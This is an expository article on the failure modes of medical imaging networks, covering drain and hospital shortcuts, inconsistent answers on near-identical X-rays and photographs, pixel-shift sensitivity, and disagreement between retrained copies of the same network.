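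In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) found no such weakness in a commercial network trained to recognise 124 findings, including drains. On 2,557 examinations, its AUC was 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side. It did no worse on patients without drains, within the 0.05 margin set for the comparison. Labelling the drain as a separate finding may help a network to distinguish it from the disease. Performance dropped most in patients who were not upright. Posture was the only one of the four tested properties that the training labels did not cover, but collapsed lungs are also harder to see in these patients. Several of the researchers worked for the company that sells the network, and the test images came from the same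 sources as the training images.

### Hip fractures and hospital routine

A shortcut can also be invisible to a person looking at the image. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai in New York. They also collected five facts about each patient, such as age and whether they had recently fallen, and 14 about how the hospital handled the examination, such as the scanner used and the urgency of the order.

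A network's summary of the pixels predicted the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, urgent orders with an AUC of 0.79, and fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The hospital facts known when the X-ray was taken predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUC of up to 0.89, and adding the image to them did not improve the result. This makes sense if patients who seem likely to have a fracture go to particular departments and scanners.

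To find out whether the fracture detector relied on such differences, Badgeley and colleagues kept the 207 test X-rays with a fracture and chose the comparison X-rays in four ways:

| Comparison X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Similar in age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, urgency and other hospital facts | 0.52 |

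In the last comparison, the detector did no better than guessing (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). A team that matched patients only on age and sex would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that the detector was sound. Such a detector could easily miss an obvious fracture in a patient who had not fallen and whose doctor ordered a routine X-ray, because everything except the bone would suggest a healthy hip.

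The design of this detector made a shortcut likely. The researchers shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels and used a network trained on everyday photographs. They reduced its output to ten numbers that captured as much of the variation between images as possible, and trained only a simple final step. The scanner was the largest source of that variation, so the ten numbers kept information about the scanner and may have lost the detail of the fracture. The training set also had only 572 X-rays with a fracture.

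In the same test, the Adelaide hip network's AUC was 0.99 with both randomly chosen and fully matched comparison patients, although there were fewer variables to match on. That network was trained on more fractures, and it used detailed images cropped to the hip joint, which removed much of what surrounds the bone. Hospital routine leaves traces that a network can use, but a network trained on enough fractures and sufficiently detailed images may perform well without them.

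Networks find patterns so easily that a respectable AUC does not show that a network has detected what the label names. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* describes how researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether patients often ate refried beans or drank beer. The AUCs were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. When the researchers removed obvious differences, such as the make of the X-ray machine, the networks found other patterns. Some of these may have come from the patients themselves, since age and sex affect both knees and drinking habits.

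### Detail that radiologists do not need

Networks may also rely on different parts of the image than radiologists do. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*. They prepared 720 mammography examinations (breast X-rays) at nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves larger shapes. Ten radiologists read each examination once, at a randomly chosen level, and five networks read every version.

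Blurring the images made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium. For soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, it made the networks worse but had no detectable effect on the radiologists. The researchers also blurred only the areas that radiologists had marked as most suspicious, or only the rest of the image, and found that much of the fine detail the networks used for soft-tissue lesions lay outside the marked areas.

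The tissue around a tumour may contain real signs of cancer that radiologists do not use, so this detail is not necessarily a shortcut. But the networks could learn to manage without it. After they were trained on blurred images, how well they separated malignant soft-tissue lesions from other cases no longer depended on the level of blur. A network trained only on sharp images might therefore miss a textbook mass on a slightly blurred image that a radiologist would read easily. Such misses would be consistent across blurred images, but nobody would see the pattern without measuring sharpness.

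The radiologists' result is less certain than the networks'. Each radiologist saw only one version of each examination, so Makino and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the missing answers, and they could have missed a small effect of blur. They also found that analysing all the lesions together would have hidden the difference between radiologists and networks.

### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

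Many developers now start from a large model already trained on a broad collection of medical images, often with their written reports. They may leave this model unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output. Recent tests show that this broader training does not remove shortcuts.

Kina and Petersen applied this method to two such models, using their imbalanced training set. MedSigLIP had an AUC of 0.89 on images where drain and disease went together and 0.57 on images where they did not. For MedImageInsight, the figures were 0.90 and 0.64. Both models did much better on the second group of images than the conventional network, whose AUC was 0.23, but the drain still had a large effect. Because the researchers had deliberately strengthened the link between drain and disease, these results don't show how large the gap would be in a hospital.

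*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six pretrained models without further training. The models compared each X-ray with a short phrase naming the disease and another meaning "no findings". Five of the six were better at finding collapsed lungs when the patients had drains. According to the abstract, all six were, but the detailed results show no such gap for CXR-CLIP. That model's AUC for collapsed lungs was only 0.45 in another dataset, so its lack of a gap doesn't show that it is reliable.

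Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they trained a classifier on one of the other five, MedCLIP. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, their counts suggest that they compared patients who had drains only with each other. A drain can't help separate the sick from the healthy when every patient has one, so a small gap does not rule out a shortcut. The drain labels were also unreliable. Software had marked drains in 46% of the X-rays without a collapsed lung, compared with 13% in the Munich hospital's data, and three of the five images the researchers checked by eye had a drain the software had missed.

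Networks can also use other diseases as shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025) presents software that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray while preserving the patient's anatomy. Its developers used the edited images to show that both conventional and pretrained networks gave sicker patients higher scores for every disease, including diseases the patients did not have. A patient with one textbook abnormality and an otherwise healthy chest would not get this increase in score. Adding edited images to the training set raised the AUC by 3% to 19% in the developers' own data and improved results for five of six diseases in outside data.

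### Other ways to miss a typical case

One plausible explanation for misses of obvious disease, though it has little direct evidence, is that the most obvious cases never reach the clinic that supplied the training images. A patient with a large, visible tumour may go straight to a surgeon and never attend a screening programme, so the network would see few advanced cases in training. Badgeley and colleagues found support for the general idea that a patient's route through a hospital shapes the data, but they did not test this particular effect. The explanation can't account for the miss of a severely displaced fracture in Adelaide, because such fractures were common there, at 36% of the total.

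A network may also fail because a lesion is larger than any in its training set. A network that has learned to recognise the whole outline of a small mass might not recognise a mass that fills most of the image. For collapsed lungs, however, two networks did better on large cases. The AUC of Rueckel and colleagues' better network rose from 0.88 for all one-sided collapses to 0.97 for those wider than 2 centimetres, and Seah and colleagues' network did best on tension pneumothorax, which is usually large. Neither result covers lesions larger than those in training, so size could still explain failures on other diseases.

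Wrong labels are a better-supported explanation, with evidence from both the worn joints in MURA and the deliberate mislabelling in CIFAR-100. *Failures Hiding in Success for Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Purkayastha, Trivedi and Gichoya, 2021) gives another example, from ChestX-ray14. Software assigned that collection's label for emphysema, a lung disease, by searching radiologists' reports. In 86% of the cases a reviewer checked, the patient actually had subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A network trained on these labels could learn to find air under the skin and overlook a typical case of the lung disease. If the test labels contained the same mistake, the network would still get a good score.

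### From erratic to consistent

The network's misses in ChestX-ray14 might have looked erratic before the radiologist recorded which X-rays showed a drain. At a threshold that gave false alarms on half of the healthy X-rays, the network missed 1% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 15% of those without. Between 80% and 90% of all the missed cases had no drain, depending on which count of drains is right.

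The presence or absence of a drain still doesn't predict each answer. At the same threshold, the network caught 85% of the collapsed lungs without a drain. The drain explains why misses are more common in one group, but something else determines which patients in that group the network misses. It could be the size of the collapse, another property that nobody has recorded, or a detail of the image.

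The missing property may not be in any medical record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checks based on recorded categories cannot detect failures caused by properties of the image signal that clinical records omit. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that the groups on which a network fails often don't match the information developers have, which is one reason to use automated searches as well as human review. Even a visible property can go unrecorded, such as the altered bone of Paget's disease in the Adelaide hip study.

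A property that goes with the errors may not cause them, because many properties occur together. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined this problem in mammography and found that architectural distortion, a pulling or puckering of the breast tissue, raised the risk of a miss even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with misses in that analysis. A team that compared only racial groups could have found a difference that came from the kinds of lesion in each group, and might then have collected more images of the wrong patients.

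## Why near-identical images get different answers

Two X-rays of the same chest, taken minutes apart, are never identical. The patient has breathed, a shoulder has moved, and the detector has recorded a new pattern of noise. A radiologist ignores these differences, but a network computes its score from the pixel values, so any of them can change the score and sometimes the answer.

Repeatability is the agreement of a network's outputs on images of the same patient under the same conditions. *EQUIP-RPT* (2026), a framework for evaluating measurements from scans, sets out the usual way to express it. For each patient, subtract the first score from the second. If the differences have mean d̄ and standard deviation s, the 95% limits of agreement are

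d̄ ± 1.96 s

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between these limits. Dividing s by √2 gives the within-subject standard deviation, the typical distance of a single score from the patient's average.

### Two films of the same chest

South Korean researchers tested commercial software that scores chest X-rays for abnormality from 0 to 100%. They used 169 patients who each had two films taken a short time apart before surgery to remove a lung nodule. The limits of agreement between the two scores were about ±30 percentage points. At a cutoff of 46%, which favours specificity, the software called one film abnormal and the other normal in 15 pairs (8.9%). Every patient had a nodule, so one of the two answers in each of those pairs was a miss. Scores varied less when the nodule was conspicuous or had a large solid part. The researchers had grants from Lunit, which makes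 the software. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* (Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues, 2022) cites the ±30% figure in arguing that developers neglect repeatability in favour of accuracy.

Four detectors and two experienced chest radiologists marked nodules and masses on both films in each of the 121 pairs that Kim and colleagues collected, so the detectors can be compared with people. For each detector or radiologist, let a be the number of lesions found on both films, b the number found only on the first, and c the number found only on the second.

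| Reader | 2a / (2a + b + c) | a / (a + b + c) |
|---|---|---|
| eDenseYOLO | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Radiologist 1 | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Mask R-CNN | 96.5% | 93.2% |
| U-Net variant | 95.0% | 90.6% |
| Radiologist 2 | 95.0% | 90.4% |
| RetinaNet | 94.2% | 89.1% |

The detectors were about as repeatable as the radiologists. But the radiologists read both films in one session and may have remembered the first when they saw the second, which would make them seem more repeatable than they were. The lesions were also large, with 68% at least 3 centimetres across.

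Neither measure counts the lesions missed on both films, so missing the same lesion twice does not lower a detector's score, but the number of these lesions can be estimated. If misses on the two films were independent, the measure in the middle column would equal the detector's sensitivity. At one of the operating points that Kim and colleagues used, eDenseYOLO had a sensitivity of 83%, far below the 98% in that column. If its sensitivity was the same on both films, it found about 81% of the lesions twice, 4% once and 15% not at all. The same arithmetic for all four detectors suggests that between three quarters and nine tenths of the misses on one film recurred on the other, so most of these errors were consistent for the patient rather than erratic.

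Repeatability is a property of a particular trained network, not of its design. In *Reproducibility of abnormality detection on chest radiographs using convolutional neural network*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2020) trained eDenseYOLO at the same hospital to find five kinds of abnormality. By the measure in the middle column, its agreement on 121 nodule pairs was now 83%. Agreement was 97% for fluid around the lung, 85% for collapsed lungs and 74% for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The last two figures are based on only 20 and 28 pairs. Cho and colleagues also noticed that agreement was highest for the abnormalities the network detected with the highest sensitivity. Some of that pattern is automatic, because a detector that misses very few abnormalities will rarely find one in one image of a pair and miss it in the other.

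### Three photographs of the same cervix

Flips can be more frequent when a nurse takes the image with a phone. Parham, Egemen and colleagues (2023), in *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping and artificial intelligence*, tested a network that sorts photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate and precancer or cancer. Nurses in Lusaka took three photographs of most women during one visit. The table compares the network's answers on the first two for 920 women:

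| | Other photograph: normal | Other photograph: indeterminate | Other photograph: precancer or cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph: normal | 377 | 67 | 15 |
| One photograph: indeterminate | 56 | 175 | 33 |
| One photograph: precancer or cancer | 8 | 19 | 170 |

The answers matched for 79% of the 920 women. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories, but for 23 women (2.5%) the network classified one photograph as normal and the other as precancer. That number is small relative to 920, but more substantial relative to the 83 women in the test set who actually had precancer or cancer.

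Some networks are more consistent. Hosny, Parmar and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for lung cancer prognostication*, trained a network on CT scans to predict whether patients with lung cancer would be alive two years after treatment began. For 32 patients who were scanned twice within 15 minutes, the network's outputs on the two scans had an intraclass correlation of 0.91. Its task was easier than that of the other networks, because an expert outlined each tumour and the software cut out a cube around its centre. Although repeatable, its predictions were not very accurate, with an AUC of about 0.70.

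### Edited copies

Repeat images are scarce, so researchers often edit existing ones. A University of Maryland team used this method to test a network that estimates bone age, a child's skeletal maturity, from an X-ray of the hand. The network had won a 2017 Radiological Society of North America contest. The team used 1,425 images from the contest and 1,202 from a collection not used to train the network. They rotated and mirrored the images, changed their brightness, contrast and resolution, swapped black and white, and added the letter that marks a left or right hand.

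AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reports that the network's bone age estimates differed from the reference by 6.9 months on average for the unedited images from the unseen collection. Turning the images upside down raised the error to 45.2 months and lowered the average estimate from 135.2 months (about 11 years) to 97.8 months (about 8 years).

When Samantha Santomartino presented her team's work, a representative of 16Bit, the company that made the network, asked, in effect, how often a hospital would give a network an upside-down image of a hand. Santomartino conceded that some of the changes were extreme, but said that rotated and oversaturated images are not uncommon in practice and that milder changes also caused errors. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025), in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*,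 note that the version they tested is no longer public and that other networks may behave differently.

The milder edits are more informative. *Stress testing deep learning models*, a summary of the full results, reports that 15 of 21 edits significantly changed the error. Mirroring the image, adjusting its contrast or adding a letter "L" made no detectable difference on the contest images but raised the error on the unseen collection, although the conference report had found no effect of markers. The network seems to have learned to ignore these changes only on images like the ones it learned from.

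The South Korean team also edited its chest films. Shifting, rotating or slanting them barely changed the scores (intraclass correlations of 0.98 or more), while blurring and sharpening changed them more (0.87 to 0.97). The real repeat films had correlations of 0.83 to 0.90, so scores varied at least as much between repeat films as they did after most of the edits.

### A narrow margin or a steep score

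The answer flips when the score moves toward the operating point by more than its margin, the distance between the two. For a small change in the image, the score changes by roughly the size of the image change multiplied by the slope, the rate at which the score responds to that change. A near-duplicate can therefore flip the answer if the margin is narrow or the slope is steep.

The chest software illustrates the effect of a narrow margin. Limits of agreement of ±30 points correspond to a within-subject standard deviation of about 11 points. If every nodule's scores followed a bell curve with this standard deviation, a nodule with an average score of 46, exactly at the cutoff, would be found on half of its films, and two of its films would disagree half the time. Two films would disagree 26% of the time at an average of 57, 4% at 68, and about 0.5% at 76. In reality, scores vary less for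 conspicuous nodules than for faint ones, which makes the contrast even sharper. Moving the cutoff would change which patients are close to it, but flips would still occur.

A network's score can change steeply with small changes in an image. Lemay and colleagues show two photographs of the same precancerous cervix, taken on the same day. The network scored one 0.01 and the other 0.98, so almost any cutoff for calling an image positive would give the two photographs different answers.

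A simple model shows how training can create such a slope. Suppose that a network reduces each photograph to one number x, the whiteness of a patch of tissue, and computes the score as 1/(1 + e^−z) with z = w(x − 0.5). If a slight change of lighting moves x from 0.45 to 0.55, the score rises from 0.40 to 0.60 when the weight w is 8, and from 0.02 to 0.98 when w is 80. As long as the training images fall on the correct side of 0.5, training favours the larger weight because it lowers the loss. For a diseased image with x = 0.55, the loss is 0.51 when w is 8 and 0.02 when w is 80. Lemay and colleagues partly attribute their results to the way training favours scores near 0 or 1 over scores near the middle.

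Lemay and colleagues and Parham and colleagues both plotted the difference between a patient's scores against their average and found the largest differences in the middle of the scale. Simple arithmetic produces part of this pattern, so it doesn't by itself show that flips mostly affect borderline cases. Two scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.1 can differ by at most 0.2, and a difference of 0.97 is possible only when the average is close to 0.5. The cervix with scores of 0.01 and 0.98 therefore sits in the middle of such a plot, although neither score was borderline. A clinic with only the first photograph would see 0.01 and have no reason for doubt. The chest films are better evidence that difficult cases flip more often, because how conspicuous a nodule is doesn't depend on the score.

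Adversarial images are the extreme case. Someone who knows the numbers inside a network can calculate which pixels to brighten and which to darken so that their tiny effects on the score add up. An image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 pixels. If each has an equally strong effect, random changes largely cancel, and their combined effect is typically √102,400 = 320 times that of one pixel. Coordinated changes of the same size have 102,400 times the effect of one pixel, or 320 times the typical effect of random changes, which is why an invisible change can reverse a confident answer. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that such images are rare in practice because they have to be built for a particular network. Adversarial images prove that there are directions in which the score changes steeply, but they don't show how often an ordinary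 second exposure follows one.

### How shrinking inside the network causes flips

Moving an image by one pixel can change a convolutional network's score. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain that this happens because most networks repeatedly discard some positions in their grid of results to save computation. If a network kept every position, moving the image should simply move the results by one pixel, because the same filters are applied everywhere. Averaging over the whole grid should then give the same score.

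Pooling is an example. The table below shows eight values from one row of a layer, first as they are and then shifted one place to the right. Ordinary pooling takes the larger value from each successive pair.

| Values in the layer | After ordinary pooling | Average | With blurring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 8 8 0 0 0 0 | 0 8 0 0 | 2 | 2 8 2 0 | 3 |
| 0 0 0 8 8 0 0 0 | 0 8 8 0 | 4 | 0 6 6 0 | 3 |

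The shift doubles the average because the two eights share a pair in the top row but fall into separate pairs in the bottom row. The right-hand columns show the fix that *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) proposed. The layer takes the larger value at every position, blurs the result by mixing each value with its two neighbours (weighted ¼, ½ and ¼), and only then discards every second value. The average is now 3 in both rows.

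The sampling theorem, a result from signal processing, explains this. Samples preserve a signal only if they are at least twice as frequent as its finest ripple. Blurring the signal removes the fine ripples before the network discards samples. Most designs left this step out, and the effect of omitting it accumulates over many layers. One network that Azulay and Weiss tested keeps only one in 60 positions in each direction, so its output is guaranteed to stay exactly the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts of the image.

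Azulay and Weiss tested how small shifts affect networks' answers on 1,000 everyday photographs. When they shifted a square crop of each photograph diagonally by one pixel, the network's first choice changed in 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the network. When they placed a small copy of the photograph on a black background and moved it by one pixel, up to 29% of the answers changed. They also trained classifiers on the output of intermediate layers. Fewer than 5% of the answers changed with an early layer, and the share rose with depth.

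These networks chose among 1,000 categories, many of them similar, so their answers had more ways to change than those of a network that chooses only between "fracture" and "no fracture". A black background is also unusual in a photograph, though not in an X-ray. Simulated shifts did not affect the chest software, which suggests that downsampling may be a smaller problem than changes in sharpness for a well-trained medical network.

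Larger models and training sets have reduced the problem without removing it. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. A random one-pixel shift changed its answer on 2.4% of photographs, and the most harmful one-pixel shift for each photograph changed its answer on 6.6%. They also used the model's representation of each photograph, a list of numbers, to find the most similar image in a collection. For 38% of photographs, some one-pixel shift changed the match. A small medical classifier trained on a large model's representations is exposed to this instability, although a good classifier may be insensitive to much of it.

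### Resizing software and machine settings

Hospitals also shrink images before the network receives them, and the software for this varies. The quickest way to halve a row of six alternating black and white pixels is to keep every second one. If the first pixel is black, a program that starts there produces a black row, and one that starts with the second pixel produces a white row. Wang and colleagues found this difference between two popular programs, Pillow and OpenCV, on an artificial pattern.

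The differences on real photographs are much smaller but still matter. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, ranged from 76.7% to 78.0% on the same photographs, depending on the program and method used to resize them. Even when both programs used a method with the same name, the accuracies were 77.4% and 78.0%. Across all the networks and settings, Wang and colleagues estimated the effect at about 1 to 5 percentage points. The choice among three common programs for decompressing images made almost no difference.

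The change in accuracy can also understate the number of flips. A rise from 77.4% to 78.0% could mean that 0.6% of the answers changed, all for the better, or that 5.3% changed from wrong to right and 4.7% from right to wrong. In the second case, a hospital that replaced its image software might see almost the same accuracy even though one patient in ten received a different answer.

Imaging machines also apply their own processing. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compared the scores that one program gave to mammograms from three manufacturers' machines. After adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women, the scores averaged 6.4 for Philips, 16.6 for Siemens and 15.8 for GE. Different women went to different machines, so the study didn't test repeat images of the same woman. But the gap makes it plausible that a woman whose score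 is close to the operating point would get a different answer at a clinic with a different manufacturer's machine.

### Look-alikes in the training set

A network can misread an image even if its training set contained a near-duplicate with the correct label, because a low average loss does not guarantee a correct answer on any particular image or on similar images.

A wrong label in the training set can make a network misread some images but not others that look the same. Suppose a typical tumour is labelled "healthy". If the network gives it a tumour score of 0.99, as it does for similar tumours, the loss for that image is 4.6, hundreds of times the loss for a correctly labelled one. A network with millions of adjustable numbers can reduce this loss by memorising the image, which lowers the score in a small region around it. A new exposure that falls within the region gets the wrong answer,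 while one just outside gets the right one, even though a radiologist can't see any difference between them.

Conflicting labels on near-identical training images can also make answers flip. If six of ten such images are labelled "diseased" and four "healthy", the single score p that minimises the loss −6 log p − 4 log(1 − p) is 0.6, which is just below the hip network's operating point of 0.62. If the network instead memorises each image's label, its score has to rise and fall steeply between the images. In either case, the answer could flip on the next near-identical image. Lemay and colleagues expect networks trained on experts' labels to vary similarly on images where the experts disagree.

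*The development of "automated visual evaluation" for cervical cancer screening* (Desai, Befano and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network tends to give "extremely erratic predictions" on equivocal photographs unless its training includes them as a separate class. The network in Zambia had such a class, which may be why most of its disagreements were by one step.

The training set may also lack the kind of variation that separates the two images. Azulay and Weiss found that even networks trained on shifted or rotated copies learn to ignore such changes only on images very similar to typical training images. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle at a certain size, so a network trains on fewer images of small or off-centre subjects. A new camera can cause the same problem. When Parham and colleagues first applied their network to photographs from a new phone, it was barely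 better than guessing, although it had trained on a very large archive of cervical images from other cameras. Adding photographs from 40 women in each category was enough to make it work.

All this makes it plausible that networks fail on near-duplicates of training images, but there is almost no direct evidence that they do. Kim and colleagues, Cho and colleagues and Parham and colleagues took their pairs from patients outside the training set, and Azulay and Weiss used test photographs. The first three studies show that networks change their answers between two new images of the same patient. None of the four measured how often a network misses a tumour when its training set included a nearly identical, correctly labelled image, and such misses may well be rare.

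Near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets have the opposite, more familiar effect of inflating accuracy, which is why developers divide images by patient. For example, a network might be right on 80% of images without a near-duplicate in the training set and 98% of images with one. If a third of the test images had one, the measured accuracy would be 86%, but the accuracy at a hospital with only new patients would be 80%.

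Desai and colleagues report a closely related inflation. Their network for cervical photographs had an AUC of 0.94 on images that the developers had used to check and adjust it during training, but 0.86 on images from the same source that played no part in training. In other words, the share of pairs of one diseased and one healthy image that the network ranked in the wrong order rose from 6% to 14%. The inflation came from reusing the same images, not from leaked near-duplicates, so the figures show only that exposure during development can inflate a score, and by how much in one case. Such inflation doesn't rule out local failures, because a network can do better than usual on look-alikes as a group and still get a few of them badly wrong.

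### Remedies

The best-documented remedy in medical imaging is averaging over dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which discourages it from relying too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Lemay and colleagues left it on, ran each image through the network many times with different parts disabled each time, and averaged the scores.

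They tried this on four tasks. For the knee, they had only one image per patient and used its mirror image as the second. The other tasks had real repeat images, including photographs of the retina in premature babies. The table shows the results for networks that choose between two answers:

| Task | Disagreement between images | Limits of agreement (scores from 0 to 1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
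| Knee arthritis | 5% → 2% | 0.27 → 0.11 | 95% → 95% |
| Cervical precancer | 23% → 13% | 0.68 → 0.33 | 73% → 75% |
| Dense breast tissue | 22% → 19% | 0.58 → 0.48 | 84% → 85% |
| Eye disease in premature babies | 31% → 25% | 0.88 → 0.55 | 81% → 85% |

Disagreement fell by an average of 7 percentage points across all tasks and classifier types. Runs beyond about 20 per image added little.

Averaging helps because each thinned network changes its answer at a slightly different place. Suppose each of 20 thinned networks gives a score close to 0 or 1. If 13 of them call one photograph positive and 11 call its near-duplicate positive, the averages are about 0.65 and 0.55 instead of, say, 0.98 and 0.01. At an operating point of 0.62, the answer still flips, but both scores are near the operating point, so a clinic can see that the case is uncertain and take another photograph. Lemay and colleagues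 also found that the averaged scores matched the actual frequency of disease more closely.

The method does not help when every thinned network misses a tumour. It also failed on some networks that estimate severity as a single number instead of choosing a category. For the eye disease, averaging raised the disagreement of one such network from 16% to 47% and lowered its accuracy from 86% to 79%. Without dropout, these severity networks were often more repeatable than the ones that chose among several categories. On cervical photographs, the severity network's limits of agreement were 0.29, compared with 0.50 for a network with three categories. But repeatability is not worth much at the accuracy these two networks reached, which was 44% for the severity network and 47% for the other. Guessing among three equally common categories would give 33%.

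Developers can make a network less sensitive to small shifts by redesigning it or by controlling the images it receives. Blurring before each reduction helps, but Azulay and Weiss call it a partial solution at best, because later steps, such as setting negative sums to zero, create new fine detail. Shifman and Weiss tested AFC, a later design based on the same theory. At least one single-pixel shift changed AFC's answer on 2.7% of photographs, compared with 10.2% for ConvNeXt-T, a standard network of similar accuracy.

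Shifman and Weiss's own method needs no new training. Their software scores every possible crop of an image using only the pixels inside it, and passes the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the image shifts by one pixel, the same crop usually scores highest again, so the network receives exactly the same input. The method reduced the share of photographs on which some one-pixel shift could change DINOv2's answer from 6.6% to 1.3%, but it also reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%. Shifts of up to nine pixels still changed the answer on 10.1% of photographs, down from 15.8%. The crop covers only about three quarters of the image, so in a chest image it could cut off the top of a lung. Two real exposures also differ in noise and posture as well as position, so the same crop would not contain the same pixels.

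Training on more varied images addresses a wider range of changes. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a bone-age network that trained on heavily altered images and had an average error of 5.6 months on altered test images, compared with the contest winner's published error of 6.8 months. This suggests that the large errors found in Maryland were avoidable, but the new network was tested only on the kinds of alteration it had trained on. Desai and colleagues recommend a quality check before scoring to catch images that are too poor for any network to read. Without one, their network returned "negative" for a badly blurred photograph and for another that didn't show a cervix.

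## When retraining or re-running changes the answer

A trained network gives the same answer every time it reads the same file. Training it again on the same images with the same settings usually produces a slightly different network, which gives different answers for some patients. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when models with the same average performance disagree about individual cases. A miss that one such network makes and another avoids is an erratic error.

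### Why training has more than one possible result

Training usually depends on chance in two ways. Some or all of the numbers in the network start at random values, and the software works through the training images in small batches in a random order. Each adjustment depends on the current numbers and the batch, so the numbers change differently in two runs. They also end up different, because a network with millions of adjustable numbers can fit the same images about equally well in many ways.

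A model with only two weights shows how this can affect a patient. Suppose two signs of a disease are either both present or both absent in every training image. The model codes each sign as 1 if present and −1 if absent, multiplies the signs by weights w₁ and w₂, and adds the results to get z. The score is 1/(1 + e^−z). The two signs always have the same value in training, so every step changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them at its random initial value.

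| | Starting weights | Weights after training | Score with both signs | Score with the first sign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 and −1 | 5 and 3 | 0.9997 | 0.88 |
| Model 2 | −1 and 1 | 3 and 5 | 0.9997 | 0.12 |

A test set of images like the training images could not distinguish these models. But if the first sign is the edge of a collapsed lung and the second is a chest drain, model 2 will miss every untreated patient. In real collections, some collapsed lungs have no drain, which pushes the model toward using the edge of the lung during training. The rarer those cases are, the weaker that push is, and the more chance can affect which sign the model learns.

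### Fifty networks trained on the same chest X-rays

Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained CheXNet 50 times. CheXNet is a well-known network for detecting 14 findings in chest radiographs. All 50 runs started from the same weights and used the same 78,468 training radiographs, and only the order of the images differed.

The researchers then compared the 50 scores for each of 22,433 test radiographs. For each finding, they took the natural logarithm of the highest score divided by the lowest. The mean was 2.45, which corresponds to a ratio of about 12. For collapsed lungs the ratio was about 24, yet the AUC stayed within a range of about 0.012 across nearly all the runs. This can happen because the AUC doesn't change if one sick patient moves down the ranking and another moves up by as much.

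The twelvefold ratio makes the problem look somewhat larger than it is, because it compares the two most extreme of 50 runs and most of the scores were tiny. The average pneumonia score was 0.012, so a twelvefold range might run from 0.003 to 0.036. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a film's scores divided by their mean, better describes a typical run. It averaged 0.543, so a typical score differed from the film's mean by about half of that mean.

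Rankings matter more for decisions. Across Zech and colleagues' 50 runs, one radiograph's pneumonia score ranged from the 48th to the 95th percentile of the test scores, and the average range over all films and findings was 43 percentile points. They seem to have ranked each score among the scores from all the runs together, so some of the range may come from runs that scored every film higher. Setting a separate operating point for each network would correct for that. They didn't count how often an answer flipped at an operating point.

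### How many patients get a different answer

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) counted changed answers in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, with 50 copies of each network design for each kind of image. The copies in each set differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The table gives the ranges across the four main designs, except for the chest X-ray error rate, which comes from two related designs.

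| Images | Training images | Error rate | Two copies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 11,959 | about 1% | under 1% |
| Abdominal CT | 34,561 | 5–8% | 4–7% |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 9–14% | 4–6% |
| Chest X-rays | 223,414 | about 17% | 3–4% |
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 12–16% | 7–11% |

The paper's headline figures are higher because it calls an image unstable if even one of the 50 copies gives a different answer. By that definition, between 1.2% and 50% of images were unstable, and that share can only grow as researchers train more copies. The last column is the relevant one for a hospital that might have received any one of the copies.

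The copies may also not all have been "equally valid." On breast ultrasound, copies of one design differed in accuracy by up to 16 percentage points, but with only 156 test images the researchers couldn't show that any copy was truly better. Their main test compared each copy's overall accuracy separately. On a more sensitive test, which compares two networks image by image, only 12% of the copies of one abdominal CT design were indistinguishable from the best copy. Picking the best of 50 copies after seeing their results exaggerates such differences, but some of the copies probably were worse.

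These experiments may understate how much two companies' products would disagree, because every copy learned from the same images. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compared decision trees, a simpler kind of model, on simulated data and found that 10,000 trees trained on one sample disagreed much less than trees trained on resampled data.

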